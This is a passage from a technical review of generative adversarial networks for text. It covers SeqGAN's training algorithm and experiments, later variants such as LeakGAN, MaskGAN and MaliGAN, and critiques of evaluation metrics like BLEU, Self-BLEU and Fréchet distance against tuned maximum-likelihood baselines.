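2. Sample texts from the generator and train the discriminator to separate them from real ones.
3. Sample new texts from the generator, estimate the action value of every token, and update the generator by policy gradient. Do this $g$ times.
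4. Sample as many texts from the generator as there are real texts, and train the discriminator on both for $k$ epochs. Do this $d$ times, with new generated texts each time.
5. Copy the generator's weights to the rollout policy again and return to step 3.

The discriminator has the same objective as in the original GAN. Steps 3 and 4 are the adversarial part. Without step 4, the generator would optimise a fixed reward, and nothing would correct it if it found unrealistic texts that scored well.

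### A test on an artificial language

Nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in a human language, so Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on an artificial one. They gave an LSTM random weights and called it the oracle. Its 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens became the real text for training. Each trained generator then wrote 100,000 sequences, which the researchers scored by their negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the oracle:

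$$\text{NLL}_{\text{oracle}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{oracle}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\right]$$

A lower score means the generator writes sequences that are more probable under the oracle. The score is Huszár's measure of a reader's displeasure, with the oracle as the reader, but it leaves out his term for variety. A generator can therefore score well by repeating a few probable sequences.

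| Training method | Oracle NLL |
|---|---|
| None (random tokens) | 10.310 |
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
| Policy gradient on BLEU | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

The formula sums over a whole sequence, but the reported values only make sense as averages per token. ChenChengKuan's version has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and choosing among them uniformly at random can't score below $\ln 5000 \approx 8.5$ per token. SeqGAN's advantage of 0.302 over maximum likelihood is therefore about 6 over 20 tokens, which means that a typical SeqGAN sequence was about 420 times as probable under the oracle as a typical sequence from the maximum-likelihood model. Yu and colleagues gave no score for the oracle's own sequences, so it is unclear how much further SeqGAN could have improved.

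The SeqGAN paper reports p-values below $10^{-6}$ for SeqGAN against each alternative. However, these tests compared the scores of individual generated sequences, and with 100,000 sequences per model even a very small difference would be statistically significant. The tests don't show whether SeqGAN would outperform the alternatives again if all the models were retrained.

In the example log that Yu and colleagues published with their code, the score levelled off near 9.07 in pre-training, then fell to 8.68 over 150 epochs of adversarial training. ChenChengKuan got a similar drop, from about 9.10 to 8.65, but reused the original code for the oracle and the discriminator. The developer of *SeqGAN PyTorch*, another reimplementation, warned that the adversarial phase sometimes barely lowers the score and can raise it.

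Comparing SeqGAN with a model trained on BLEU helps separate the effect of the discriminator from that of reinforcement learning. That model also used policy gradients and rollouts, but its reward was the BLEU score against the training data. It did only slightly better than scheduled sampling. Yu and colleagues concluded that a learned reward guides the generator more generally and effectively than a predefined one.

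Later evidence also counts against BLEU as a reward. In *Neural Text Generation*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained a generator on BLEU, found that all its texts followed a single pattern, and left the model out of their results. SeqGAN's discriminator could in principle learn to reject such a pattern, whereas BLEU would keep rewarding it.

### Balancing the two networks

SeqGAN's stability depended heavily on how much the discriminator trained between generator updates. Yu and colleagues compared four schedules on the artificial language:

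| Generator updates per round ($g$) | New sets of generated text ($d$) | Epochs on each set ($k$) | Discriminator epochs per generator update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | Fast improvement, then instability |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 | Less unstable |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Stable |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | Stable, with better overall performance |

In the first schedule, the generator makes 100 updates against a discriminator trained only on its older output. The generator improves quickly at first, but its text soon differs from anything the discriminator learned to reject. A high score then no longer means the text is realistic, and Yu and colleagues described the signal as increasingly misleading. With one generator update per round, the discriminator trains on the new output before the generator's text changes much.

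The rollout policy may have added to the instability. The algorithm refreshes it only after the discriminator has trained, so by the hundredth update the rollouts come from a generator that is 99 updates out of date. The action values are then based on how the old generator would have finished the sentence. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

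Yu and colleagues attributed the fourth schedule's success to the variety of its generated text. In each round, the discriminator trains on five different sets of 10,000 generated sequences, each combined with the same 10,000 real ones. But it also trains for 15 epochs instead of 10, which could explain some of the improvement.

With this schedule, most of the computing time goes to retraining the discriminator, even though rollouts take a lot of time for each text the generator learns from. Fifteen epochs on 20,000 sequences means the discriminator processes 300,000 training examples for every generator update. If that update uses a batch of 64 texts, as in ChenChengKuan's version, the discriminator has to score only 19,520 rollouts and finished texts.

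The results seem to conflict with the idea that an overly strong discriminator is harmful. Yu and colleagues argued that a discriminator must consistently tell real from generated text to give a meaningful signal, and cited the original GAN proof, which assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum. But their generator had already learned from real text, and they used dropout and L2 regularisation to keep the discriminator from overfitting. *SeqGAN PyTorch* still advises against training the discriminator until it is too powerful to give useful feedback.

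Pre-training had a large effect too. When Yu and colleagues stopped it after 20 epochs, the adversarial phase improved the generator slowly and unstably. They attributed this to sparse rewards, reasoning that a generator with so little pre-training still behaves almost at random.

SeqGAN's published log does not fit this explanation very well. By epoch 20, the oracle score had fallen from 10.17 to 9.13, about 95% of its total improvement during pre-training, so the generator was already far from random by this measure. The pre-training experiment may have used different settings from the logged run, or the discriminator may have found faults that barely affect the oracle score. Either way, the experiment is clearer evidence for thorough pre-training than for the proposed reason.

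### Poems, speeches and folk tunes

Yu and colleagues then trained SeqGAN on 16,394 classical Chinese quatrains, each with 20 characters in four lines. They mixed 20 real poems with 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from a maximum-likelihood model, and asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry whether a person or a machine had written each one. The human score is how often the experts judged that a person had written the poem. BLEU-2 measures how much the single characters and character pairs in the generated poems overlap with those in the whole test set.

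| Source of poems | Human score | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.4165 | 0.6670 |
| SeqGAN | 0.5356 | 0.7389 |
| Real poems | 0.6011 | 0.746 |

On the human score, SeqGAN closed about two-thirds of the gap between maximum likelihood and real poems (p = 0.0034 for SeqGAN against maximum likelihood). This was the strongest real-world result, since common character pairs can raise a BLEU score more easily than they can convince an expert. But it rests on 20 poems from each model, and another 20 might have scored differently. The experts also took about 40% of the real poems for machine output, so the task was hard. Because they judged poems one at a time, their scores could not show whether SeqGAN's poems had become less varied.

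The second text task used 11,092 paragraphs from Barack Obama's political speeches. SeqGAN raised BLEU-3 from 0.519 to 0.556 and BLEU-4 from 0.416 to 0.427. Yu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the generated speeches, so these scores are the only evidence of improvement. They show that SeqGAN's output shared more short word sequences with real speeches, which a model can achieve by overusing common phrases.

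SeqGAN also generated music with the same algorithm, treating each tune as a sequence of discrete pitches. The data were 695 folk tunes, sampled every 0.4 seconds and coded as numbers from 1 to 88, one for each piano key. SeqGAN raised BLEU-4 from 0.9210 to 0.9406 and reduced the mean squared error in pitch from 22.38 to 20.62.

### How the results looked in 2016 and in 2018

At the time, these results were good evidence for adversarial training. SeqGAN beat maximum likelihood on every task, including the one with human judges. On the artificial language, it improved a generator after maximum-likelihood training had stopped helping, without changing the network's structure. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial training could overcome the limitations of maximum likelihood. SeqGAN also beat scheduled sampling, then a prominent remedy for exposure bias, although no experiment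 measured exposure bias directly.

The 2016 experiments, now mainly of historical interest, showed that adversarial training on discrete text could work, but they did not include a comparison with a maximum-likelihood model sampled at a lower temperature. Less favourable results soon followed. In 2018, Lu and colleagues, whose team included three of SeqGAN's four creators, tested several generators on image captions and news sentences. SeqGAN and maximum likelihood had similar BLEU scores on the short captions, but maximum likelihood did better on the longer news sentences, with a BLEU-4 of 0.249 compared with SeqGAN's 0.178.

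SeqGAN's news sentences were also less varied than those from maximum likelihood. SeqGAN scored 0.463 on Self-BLEU-4, which measures overlap among a model's own outputs, while maximum likelihood scored 0.316. Lu and colleagues named two main problems with SeqGAN: learning could stop too early when the discriminator became too strong, and the policy gradient led to mode collapse, often towards short sentences that were easier to get right.

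## What did the models after SeqGAN change?

The text GANs of 2017 to 2019 mostly kept SeqGAN's basic design, in which a generator writes one token at a time and a second network, the discriminator, evaluates the result. Researchers changed what the discriminator outputs, how they estimate the gradient, or how the generator's output reaches the discriminator. Most of these models still relied on maximum likelihood for part of their training, and most were evaluated with the tests from the SeqGAN paper.

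### Ranking instead of classifying

A discriminator that confidently rejects every generated text gives the generator little to learn from. Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, replaced it with a ranker, which scores each sentence relative to others. Their model, RankGAN, turns sentences into feature vectors and measures the cosine similarity $\alpha(s|u)$ between a sentence $s$ and a human-written reference $u$. It then compares that similarity with those of the sentences in a comparison set $C$:

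$$P(s|u,C) = \frac{\exp(\gamma\,\alpha(s|u))}{\sum_{s' \in C \cup \{s\}} \exp(\gamma\,\alpha(s'|u))}$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the score favours the closest match, and the final score averages $P$ over several references. The ranker compares each generated sentence with real ones, and each real sentence with generated ones. It learns to rank the real sentences higher, while the generator learns to write sentences that outrank them, using policy gradients and rollouts as in SeqGAN.

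On SeqGAN's artificial language, Lin and colleagues compared one real and one generated sequence at a time. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with two sequences the score can't fall below $1/(1+e^{2\gamma})$, which is about 0.12 when $\gamma = 1$. This minimum, which an ordinary discriminator lacks, keeps the reward away from zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranker will distinguish a bad sentence from a slightly better one.

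RankGAN beat SeqGAN in both human evaluations. Native Chinese speakers gave its poems an average of 4.52 out of 10, compared with 3.58 for SeqGAN's and 6.69 for human poets'. The results for image captions were similar. Neither evaluation included a maximum-likelihood model. Lin and colleagues also claimed that ranking made the wording more diverse, but they did not measure diversity.

### Leaking the discriminator's features

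A discriminator computes its score from a long vector of features, which contains far more information than the score. *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) introduced LeakGAN, which gives the generator these features before it produces each word.

The generator has two LSTMs, a manager and a worker. The manager reads the features $f_t$ of the text so far and outputs a goal $g_t$, a direction in feature space. The worker reads the latest word and outputs a short vector for every word in the vocabulary. The dot product of each vector with a summary of the last few goals gives that word's logit.

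Training rewards the worker for following the goals:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(f_t - f_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

With $c = 4$, the reward is high if the features have moved in the directions the manager chose over the last four words. The worker therefore gets a signal at every word. The manager learns to predict which directions lead to high discriminator scores, but it still needs rollouts to estimate those scores. LeakGAN needs its discriminator even when generating text after training, whereas other GANs can discard theirs.

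Guo and colleagues dealt with tiny rewards by ranking the texts in each batch and replacing each score with a fixed value for its rank. In a batch of 64, the best text gets about 0.997 and the worst about 0.002, even if their original scores were 0.0003 and 0.0001. This makes the signal large again, but it also amplifies accidental differences if the discriminator can't rank bad texts sensibly.

The LeakGAN paper also reported the oracle's score on real sequences, 5.750, which was missing from the SeqGAN paper. Maximum likelihood scored 9.038, so SeqGAN's 8.736 closed only 9% of the gap. RankGAN closed 24% with 8.247, and LeakGAN closed 61% with 7.038. On sequences of 40 tokens, SeqGAN was barely ahead of maximum likelihood (10.310 against 10.411), while LeakGAN scored 7.191.

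LeakGAN's gains did not come from adversarial training alone. It was ahead of the other models during pre-training, which Guo and colleagues attributed to its hierarchical architecture. They also trained at a higher temperature and generated at a lower one, which can improve samples without a discriminator.

In the human evaluation, readers judged 55% of LeakGAN's news sentences to be real, compared with 24% of SeqGAN's and 65% of the real ones. The comparison again included no maximum-likelihood model.

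### A reward for each word

*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) changed the task so that the discriminator could judge individual words. The generator fills in blanks in a real text, and the discriminator estimates the probability that each filled-in word is the original. In the earlier sentence about a budget that "would purple", this discriminator can penalise "purple" without penalising "The minister said".

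The discriminator also needs the positions of the blanks as input. Fedus and colleagues give the example "the director director guided the series". The original might have been "the associate director guided" or "the director expertly guided", so either "director" could be the mistake. Without the positions, their discriminator gave both words the same probability of being real.

The reward for a word is $r_t = \log D$, and its return $R_t$ adds the rewards of the words after it, with a discount for later ones. The generator's update is

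$$\sum_t (R_t - b_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, \text{context})$$

Here $b_t$ is a reward baseline from the critic, a third network output that predicts the return from the text so far. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this an actor-critic method. SeqGAN had no baseline, and Fedus and colleagues found that adding the critic cut the variance of their gradient estimates by an order of magnitude.

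The MaskGAN paper compared its model with the same network trained only by maximum likelihood. For this test, both models wrote whole texts with no context, as in ordinary language modelling. Raters preferred MaskGAN's film reviews in 44% of comparisons and the other model's in 18%, with no preference in the rest. On Penn Treebank news text, the margin was smaller, 35% to 26%.

The improvement came with some loss of variety. About 88% of MaskGAN's four-word sequences were unique, compared with 93% for the maximum-likelihood version. MaskGAN's perplexity on real validation text also rose steadily during adversarial training, reaching 400 in the final model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a high value means the model assigns low probability to real text. Fedus and colleagues considered the rise acceptable because sample quality had not declined.

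Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also gave every word its own reward, but without blanks. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of expert behaviour, which in this case are human-written texts. The method assumes that people write a text $x$ with probability

$$p_\phi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_t r_\phi(x_{1:t-1}, x_t)\right)$$

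where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward network $r_\phi$ learns to raise the total reward of real texts and lower that of generated ones, so it takes the place of the discriminator. The generator maximises its expected reward plus its own entropy, $H$, which measures variety:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[R_\phi(x)\right] + H(p_\theta) = -D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_\phi) + \log Z$$

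The right-hand side is Huszár's reverse KL, with the learned distribution $p_\phi$ in place of the true one, so the generator does best by matching $p_\phi$. The entropy term adds $-\log p_\theta$ to each word's return, which favours words the generator rarely chooses.

Shi and colleagues argued that the method reduces mode collapse because $p_\phi$ is never zero. This can't be the whole explanation, since reverse KL was lower for the narrow model in the earlier weather-and-sport example even though every category had some probability. Any improvement more likely comes from the explicit reward for variety, which SeqGAN lacks. On the artificial language, the method scored 6.913, slightly better than LeakGAN.

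### Reweighting the samples

MaliGAN, which Che, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, is an attempt to recover the maximum-likelihood gradient from a discriminator. As shown earlier, REINFORCE gives that gradient when the reward is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_\theta(x)$. An optimal discriminator supplies exactly this ratio:

$$r_D(x) = \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

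To reduce the noise that this ratio causes, Che and colleagues divided it by its sum over the batch:

$$\nabla_\theta \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\frac{r_D(x_i)}{\sum_j r_D(x_j)} - b\right) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

Suppose a batch contains four texts with discriminator scores of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. The normalised weights are about 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25 makes the first two texts less likely and the last one more likely, even though the discriminator rejected all four. Normalising introduces some bias in small batches, but it removes most of the variance caused by excellent texts that the generator almost never writes.

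Che and colleagues described raising $b$ slowly from 0 to 1, and the weights should sum to zero when $b$ reaches 1. In the printed formula, they sum to zero at $b = 1/m$, so their version presumably multiplies the normalised weights by the batch size $m$.

The full version of MaliGAN also shortens the part of the text that the generator has to write. The first $N$ words come from a real sentence and receive an ordinary maximum-likelihood update, while the generator writes several endings and learns from their relative weights. The weights are normalised only among endings to the same sentence, so one very good sample can't drown out the others. On the Penn Treebank, where sentences had at most 35 words, training started with $N = 30$ and lowered it in steps of five, so most of the training signal for long sentences came from maximum likelihood at first.

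MaliGAN reduced test perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 138.2 to 123.8. Maximum likelihood optimises perplexity directly on the training data, and MaliGAN approximates the same forward KL, so a better objective can't explain the gain. Che and colleagues thought their method was less prone to overfitting because a generator that reproduces noise in the training data writes text the discriminator can easily reject. The simpler version without real prefixes reached 125.3, so most of the improvement came from reweighting after pre-training.

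In *ReGAN*, Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues (2018) instead used REBAR and RELAX, two gradient estimators that use a smooth approximation to reduce variance without introducing bias. They reported more stable training.

### Backpropagating through smooth text

Other models kept backpropagation by replacing the sampled words with continuous approximations. The Gumbel-softmax GAN of Kusner and Hernández-Lobato uses the same ratio as MaliGAN, but its generator minimises $-\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$, averaged over its own samples. With an optimal discriminator, this average is the reverse KL. Taking the logarithm therefore turns MaliGAN's mode-covering objective into a mode-seeking one, at least for the approximated text that the discriminator receives.

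de Rosa and Papa considered this early model no match for RelGAN, a Gumbel-softmax model from 2019. RelGAN replaced the LSTM generator with a relational memory, a set of memory slots that exchange information by self-attention at every word. de Rosa and Papa regard this as its main advantage, because it helps the generator connect distant words. The discriminator examines several different embeddings of each text. RelGAN also has an adjustable inverse temperature, $\beta$, which corresponds to $1/\tau$ in the earlier formula. According to *Adversarial System Variant Approximation to Quantify Process Model Generalization* (2020), which applied RelGAN outside language, this setting controls the trade-off between quality and diversity.

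TextGAN, by Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, changed the generator's goal as well. Instead of trying to fool the discriminator, the generator tries to match the distribution of discriminator features across real and generated sentences. The loss is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(f,f')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\tilde f,\tilde f')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(f,\tilde f)]$$

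Here $f$ and $f'$ are the features of two real sentences, $\tilde f$ and $\tilde f'$ are the features of two generated sentences, and $k$ measures similarity. The middle term penalises a generator whose sentences are all alike. Suppose real text is half weather and half sport, and $k$ is 1 for sentences on the same topic and 0 otherwise. A generator that writes only about sport has a loss of 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, while one that covers both topics equally has a loss of zero.

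The discriminator in turn is trained to find features on which real and generated text differ. It must also reconstruct the noise vector behind each generated sentence, which discourages it from discarding information. Zhang and colleagues claimed less mode collapse and better quantitative results. Comparing high-dimensional features reliably requires large batches, so they proposed compressing the features or matching means and covariances accumulated over several batches. Guo and colleagues pointed out that the generator still receives its signal only when the sentence is complete.

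FM-GAN, the model in *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (2018), replaced MMD with the smallest total distance over all ways of matching real features to generated ones. It passes gradients through a softmax instead of a hard choice of word, and all its randomness comes from the initial noise vector. The generator therefore defines no explicit probability for a text, so it can't be evaluated by perplexity in the usual way.

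### Cooperative Training

Cooperative Training, from *CoT* (2018), removes the contest between the networks. It replaces the discriminator with a mediator, a language model trained by maximum likelihood on an equal mixture of real and generated text. The generator is trained to reduce an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated text, which uses the mediator's next-word probabilities to approximate the mixture. An accurate mediator serves both networks' objectives, so neither network is trained to make the other fail.

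In *CoT*, the mediator gives a probability for every possible next word, so the generator gets detailed feedback without REINFORCE. *CoT* reports better quality, diversity and stability than competing methods, with no maximum-likelihood pre-training of the generator. The training drops one term of the gradient, and finding a low-variance way to restore part of it remained future work.

### What still depended on maximum likelihood

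Cooperative Training was unusual in not needing a pretrained generator. The table compares it with SeqGAN and six of the other models.

| Model | Main mechanism | Gradient estimator | Role of maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | Discriminator scores completed texts | Policy gradient with rollouts | Pre-training |
| RankGAN | Ranking replaces the binary score | Policy gradient with rollouts | Pre-training stage, method unspecified |
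| LeakGAN | Discriminator features guide a manager and worker | Policy gradient for the worker, reward-weighted goal matching for the manager | Pre-training, then occasional epochs during adversarial training |
| MaskGAN | Rewards for individual filled-in words | Policy gradient with a critic | Pre-training in two stages |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Learned reward per word, plus entropy | Policy gradient with an entropy term | Pre-training |
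| MaliGAN | Weights based on $D/(1-D)$ | Policy gradient with batch-normalised weights | Optional pre-training; updates on real prefixes in the full version |
| Gumbel-softmax GAN | Smooth mixtures replace sampled tokens | Backpropagation through the relaxation | None described |
| Cooperative Training | Mediator models real and generated text | Next-word probabilities, without REINFORCE | No generator pre-training; the mediator learns by maximum likelihood |

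Before starting MaskGAN's adversarial training, Fedus and colleagues pre-trained a language model, then trained the generator to fill in blanks, and chose the best result from 500 runs. Shi and colleagues found that their method worked best with 50 epochs of pre-training for 20-token sequences, but only 10 for 40-token sequences.

LeakGAN alternated adversarial training with maximum-likelihood training, for example running one maximum-likelihood epoch after every 15 adversarial epochs. Guo and colleagues said that this reduced mode collapse and kept the generator from moving too far from the maximum-likelihood solution. Because both methods shaped the final model, we can't tell from its scores alone how much the adversarial updates contributed.

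De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained ScratchGAN without pre-training in 2019. This was still notable enough in 2022 that *InitialGAN* has "Completely Random Initialization" in its title.

### SeqGAN's tests as the standard

RankGAN, LeakGAN and the inverse-reinforcement-learning generator all reported the oracle's score on SeqGAN's artificial language. Shi and colleagues copied the scores of earlier models from the papers that introduced them, so the apparent steady progress from 8.736 to 6.913 was not measured in a single controlled experiment. Most of the new papers also reported BLEU against real text, often on the same Chinese poems.

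The maximum-likelihood baseline's score could also differ between papers. On five-character poems, Che and colleagues reported a baseline BLEU-2 of 0.693, compared with 0.667 in the SeqGAN paper. That difference is more than a third of SeqGAN's reported gain, though the two set-ups may not be otherwise comparable.

Shi and colleagues added backward BLEU, which measures how well generated texts cover the word sequences in real ones, because the oracle score and ordinary BLEU don't measure variety. On image captions, their model scored 0.660 for sequences of up to four words, compared with 0.551 for maximum likelihood, 0.549 for LeakGAN and 0.513 for SeqGAN. LeakGAN scored 0.699 on ordinary BLEU, above the 0.598 for real captions, and they suspected that LeakGAN was repeating safe patterns.

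## Did text GANs beat maximum likelihood when both were tuned?

No text GAN clearly beat a tuned maximum-likelihood model in comparisons published in 2018 and 2019. At the same level of variety, maximum likelihood did better. Many earlier claims for GANs rested on scores that a generator can improve by producing a narrower range of text, so much of this work went into finding better measures.

### Scores that ignore variety

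SeqGAN's artificial-language test scores a generator by how improbable its output is under the oracle. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a software platform for comparing text generators, call this score NLL-oracle. Suppose an oracle knows only four sentences and writes them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A generator that copies it perfectly scores

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 1.28$$

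in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Sampling the same generator at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The score improves to 1.14, even though the generator no longer matches the oracle.

| Generator | NLL-oracle | NLL-test |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Perfect copy sampled at α = 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Always the most probable sentence | 0.92 | infinite |

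The generator that has lost three of the four sentences gets the best NLL-oracle score. The last column is NLL-test, which Zhu and colleagues proposed as a counterpart. It averages how improbable real text is under the generator, so the perfect copy scores best. But it can't be computed for some GANs, because they don't assign probabilities to text.

BLEU has the same weakness as NLL-oracle. For a generated sentence, BLEU-$n$ is

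$$\text{BLEU-}n = b\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of its $k$-word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts, and $b$ is a penalty for being too short. In translation the references are a few correct versions of one sentence. Text-GAN researchers used a whole corpus instead, so a generator can get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence.

A high BLEU score doesn't guarantee that the sentences are good. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues fitted a 5-gram model to EMNLP 2017 News, a collection of news sentences that many text-GAN papers used. The model chooses each word based on how often it followed the previous four words in the training data, and smooths the counts so that unseen sequences keep a little probability. Its BLEU-5 was 20.67 out of 100, almost the same as the 20.73 for the training data. Yet one of its sentences includes "more than the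 actual match to thank the British way of the seven years". The model can score well because BLEU-5 compares sequences of at most five words, which a 5-gram model is good at reproducing.

Caccia and Caccia noticed a similar problem when they adjusted a maximum-likelihood model's temperature until its BLEU matched that of the training data. At that temperature, about 0.95, the sentences often made little sense as a whole. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice as high as for real text.

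### Measuring variety

Zhu and colleagues proposed Self-BLEU as a measure of variety. It is the average BLEU score of a model's generated sentences, each computed with the model's other sentences as references. A high score means the sentences resemble each other. Self-BLEU doesn't measure quality, so a generator that strings words together at random would get a very good (low) score.

Researchers also calculate it in different ways, so values from different papers are hard to compare. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) scores one set of samples against a second set from the same model. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) compares outputs from five random seeds.

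Another pair of measures uses a separate language model, and lower is better for both. The language-model (LM) score measures how improbable the generated text is under a model trained on real text. A generator that repeats a few likely sentences does well on this measure too. The reverse LM score measures how improbable real text is under a model trained on the generated text. This score gets worse if the generated sentences are faulty, because the model learns the wrong patterns, or if they lack variety, because the model then predicts other kinds of sentences poorly.

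In *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018), Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues applied both scores to variational autoencoders, which generate each sentence from a random vector. (They call the reverse LM score "forward cross entropy" and the ordinary LM score "reverse cross entropy".) One of these models got an LM score of 65.46, better than the 75.38 of real sentences. They took this as a clear sign of mode collapse. Human raters, who scored each sentence separately, still gave the model 3.46 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 2.69 for an ordinary language model.

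Cífka and colleagues also adapted the Fréchet distance from research on images, where it was already popular. A pretrained network converts each sentence into an embedding, in their case a list of 4,096 numbers. The method fits one normal distribution to the embeddings of real sentences and another to those of generated sentences. With means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, the distance is

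$$\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

In one dimension this reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$. If the real embeddings have a standard deviation of 1, a generator with the right mean but half the spread gets 0.25, as does one with the right spread whose mean is off by 0.5, so the distance doesn't show which kind of error occurred. It also assumes that embeddings follow a normal distribution, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that it gives somewhat worse scores to unusually short or long sentences, even real ones.

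Semeniuta and colleagues tested the measures by damaging real text in known ways. When they removed whole topics, the Fréchet distance rose sharply, but BLEU and Self-BLEU did not reflect the loss. BLEU also changed little when they deleted words at random. Swapping words affected BLEU but had less effect on the Fréchet distance. Only the reverse LM score responded clearly to all three kinds of damage, but it took too much compute to use for tuning. None of the measures detects memorisation, so a model that reproduced random training sentences would get excellent scores on all of them.

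### A comparison with repeated runs

Most text-GAN papers reported only each model's best run. Semeniuta and colleagues suspected that these results owed a lot to luck, so they compared an ordinary language model with eight GAN variants. All the models trained on about 600,000 sentences from a textual inference dataset. For each model, the team tried up to 100 random settings of hyperparameters, such as learning rates, and chose the setting with the best Fréchet distance. They then retrained the model seven times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Three raters per sentence scored 200 samples from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

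| Model | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | LM score | Reverse LM score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.204 | 0.273 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, discriminator scores each step | 0.192 | 0.364 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN with rollouts | 0.213 | 0.348 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| LeakGAN, best of three versions by Fréchet distance | 0.210 | 0.352 | 35.9 | 99.5 | 3.22 |
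| Wasserstein GAN with an LSTM generator | 0.197 | 1.464 | 221 | 2,273 | 1.40 |

Human raters gave real sentences a score of 4.27. BLEU can be misleading. The Wasserstein GAN's BLEU-4 was within 0.01 of the language model's, although the GAN produced sentences such as "a little girl is wearing dogss".

The simplest SeqGAN was the only GAN that performed about as well as the language model. It had a better LM score and a slightly higher human rating, but a worse Fréchet distance and reverse LM score. Its lead in the human ratings, 0.12, was smaller than the standard deviation across its runs, 0.22. Semeniuta and colleagues wrote that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model, and that the language model wasn't convincingly better than this SeqGAN either. In their conclusion they made a stronger claim, that tuned language models did better than all the GANs. This fits the Fréchet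 distances but not every column of the table.

In the hyperparameter search, GANs pre-trained by maximum likelihood got their best Fréchet distances with the lowest generator learning rate, which Semeniuta and colleagues described as equivalent to doing no GAN training at all. BLEU did improve during adversarial training. A lower temperature would also produce better samples with less variety, but this study did not vary the temperature.

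### Estimating a GAN's probabilities

Language-model researchers usually compare models by the probability they give to held-out text. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (2018), Tevet, Habib and colleagues extended this test to GANs whose generators output tokens without probabilities. They gave the generator a prefix of real text, let it choose the next character $N$ times with fresh randomness, and counted the results:

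$$\tilde q(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n(v)$$

Here $g_n(v)$ is 1 if the $n$-th sample is the character $v$, and 0 otherwise. If "e" comes up 500 times in 2,000 samples, its estimated probability is 0.25. They could then compute the average cost of real text in bits per character:

$$\text{BPC} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 \tilde q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

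Lower values are better. The test text came from Wikipedia and contained only the 26 letters and the space character, so guessing uniformly at random gives $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ bits per character.

Tevet and colleagues' worst-case bound calls for more than 4.3 million samples per position to get every character's probability to within 0.001 with 99% confidence. They used 2,000, because by then the last ten samples hardly changed the average. That test is lenient, since ten samples can never move an average of 2,000 by more than 0.005. But SeqGAN computes probabilities internally, so they could check the estimate against the true value, and it was only about 0.1 bits too high.

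| Model | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 1.19 |
| SeqGAN after maximum-likelihood pre-training | 1.85 |
| SeqGAN after adversarial training | 1.99 |
| Recurrent GAN without pre-training (estimated) | 3.31 |
| Uniform guessing | 4.75 |

Most of the large gap that Tevet and colleagues emphasised between GANs and the best language models has nothing to do with adversarial training. SeqGAN was already far behind before its adversarial training began, and the best language models used more advanced networks. It is fairer to compare the same SeqGAN before and after adversarial training, when its loss rose by 0.14 bits per character. Over 100 characters this adds up to 14 bits, which means the model gives a typical real passage a probability about 16,000 times lower.

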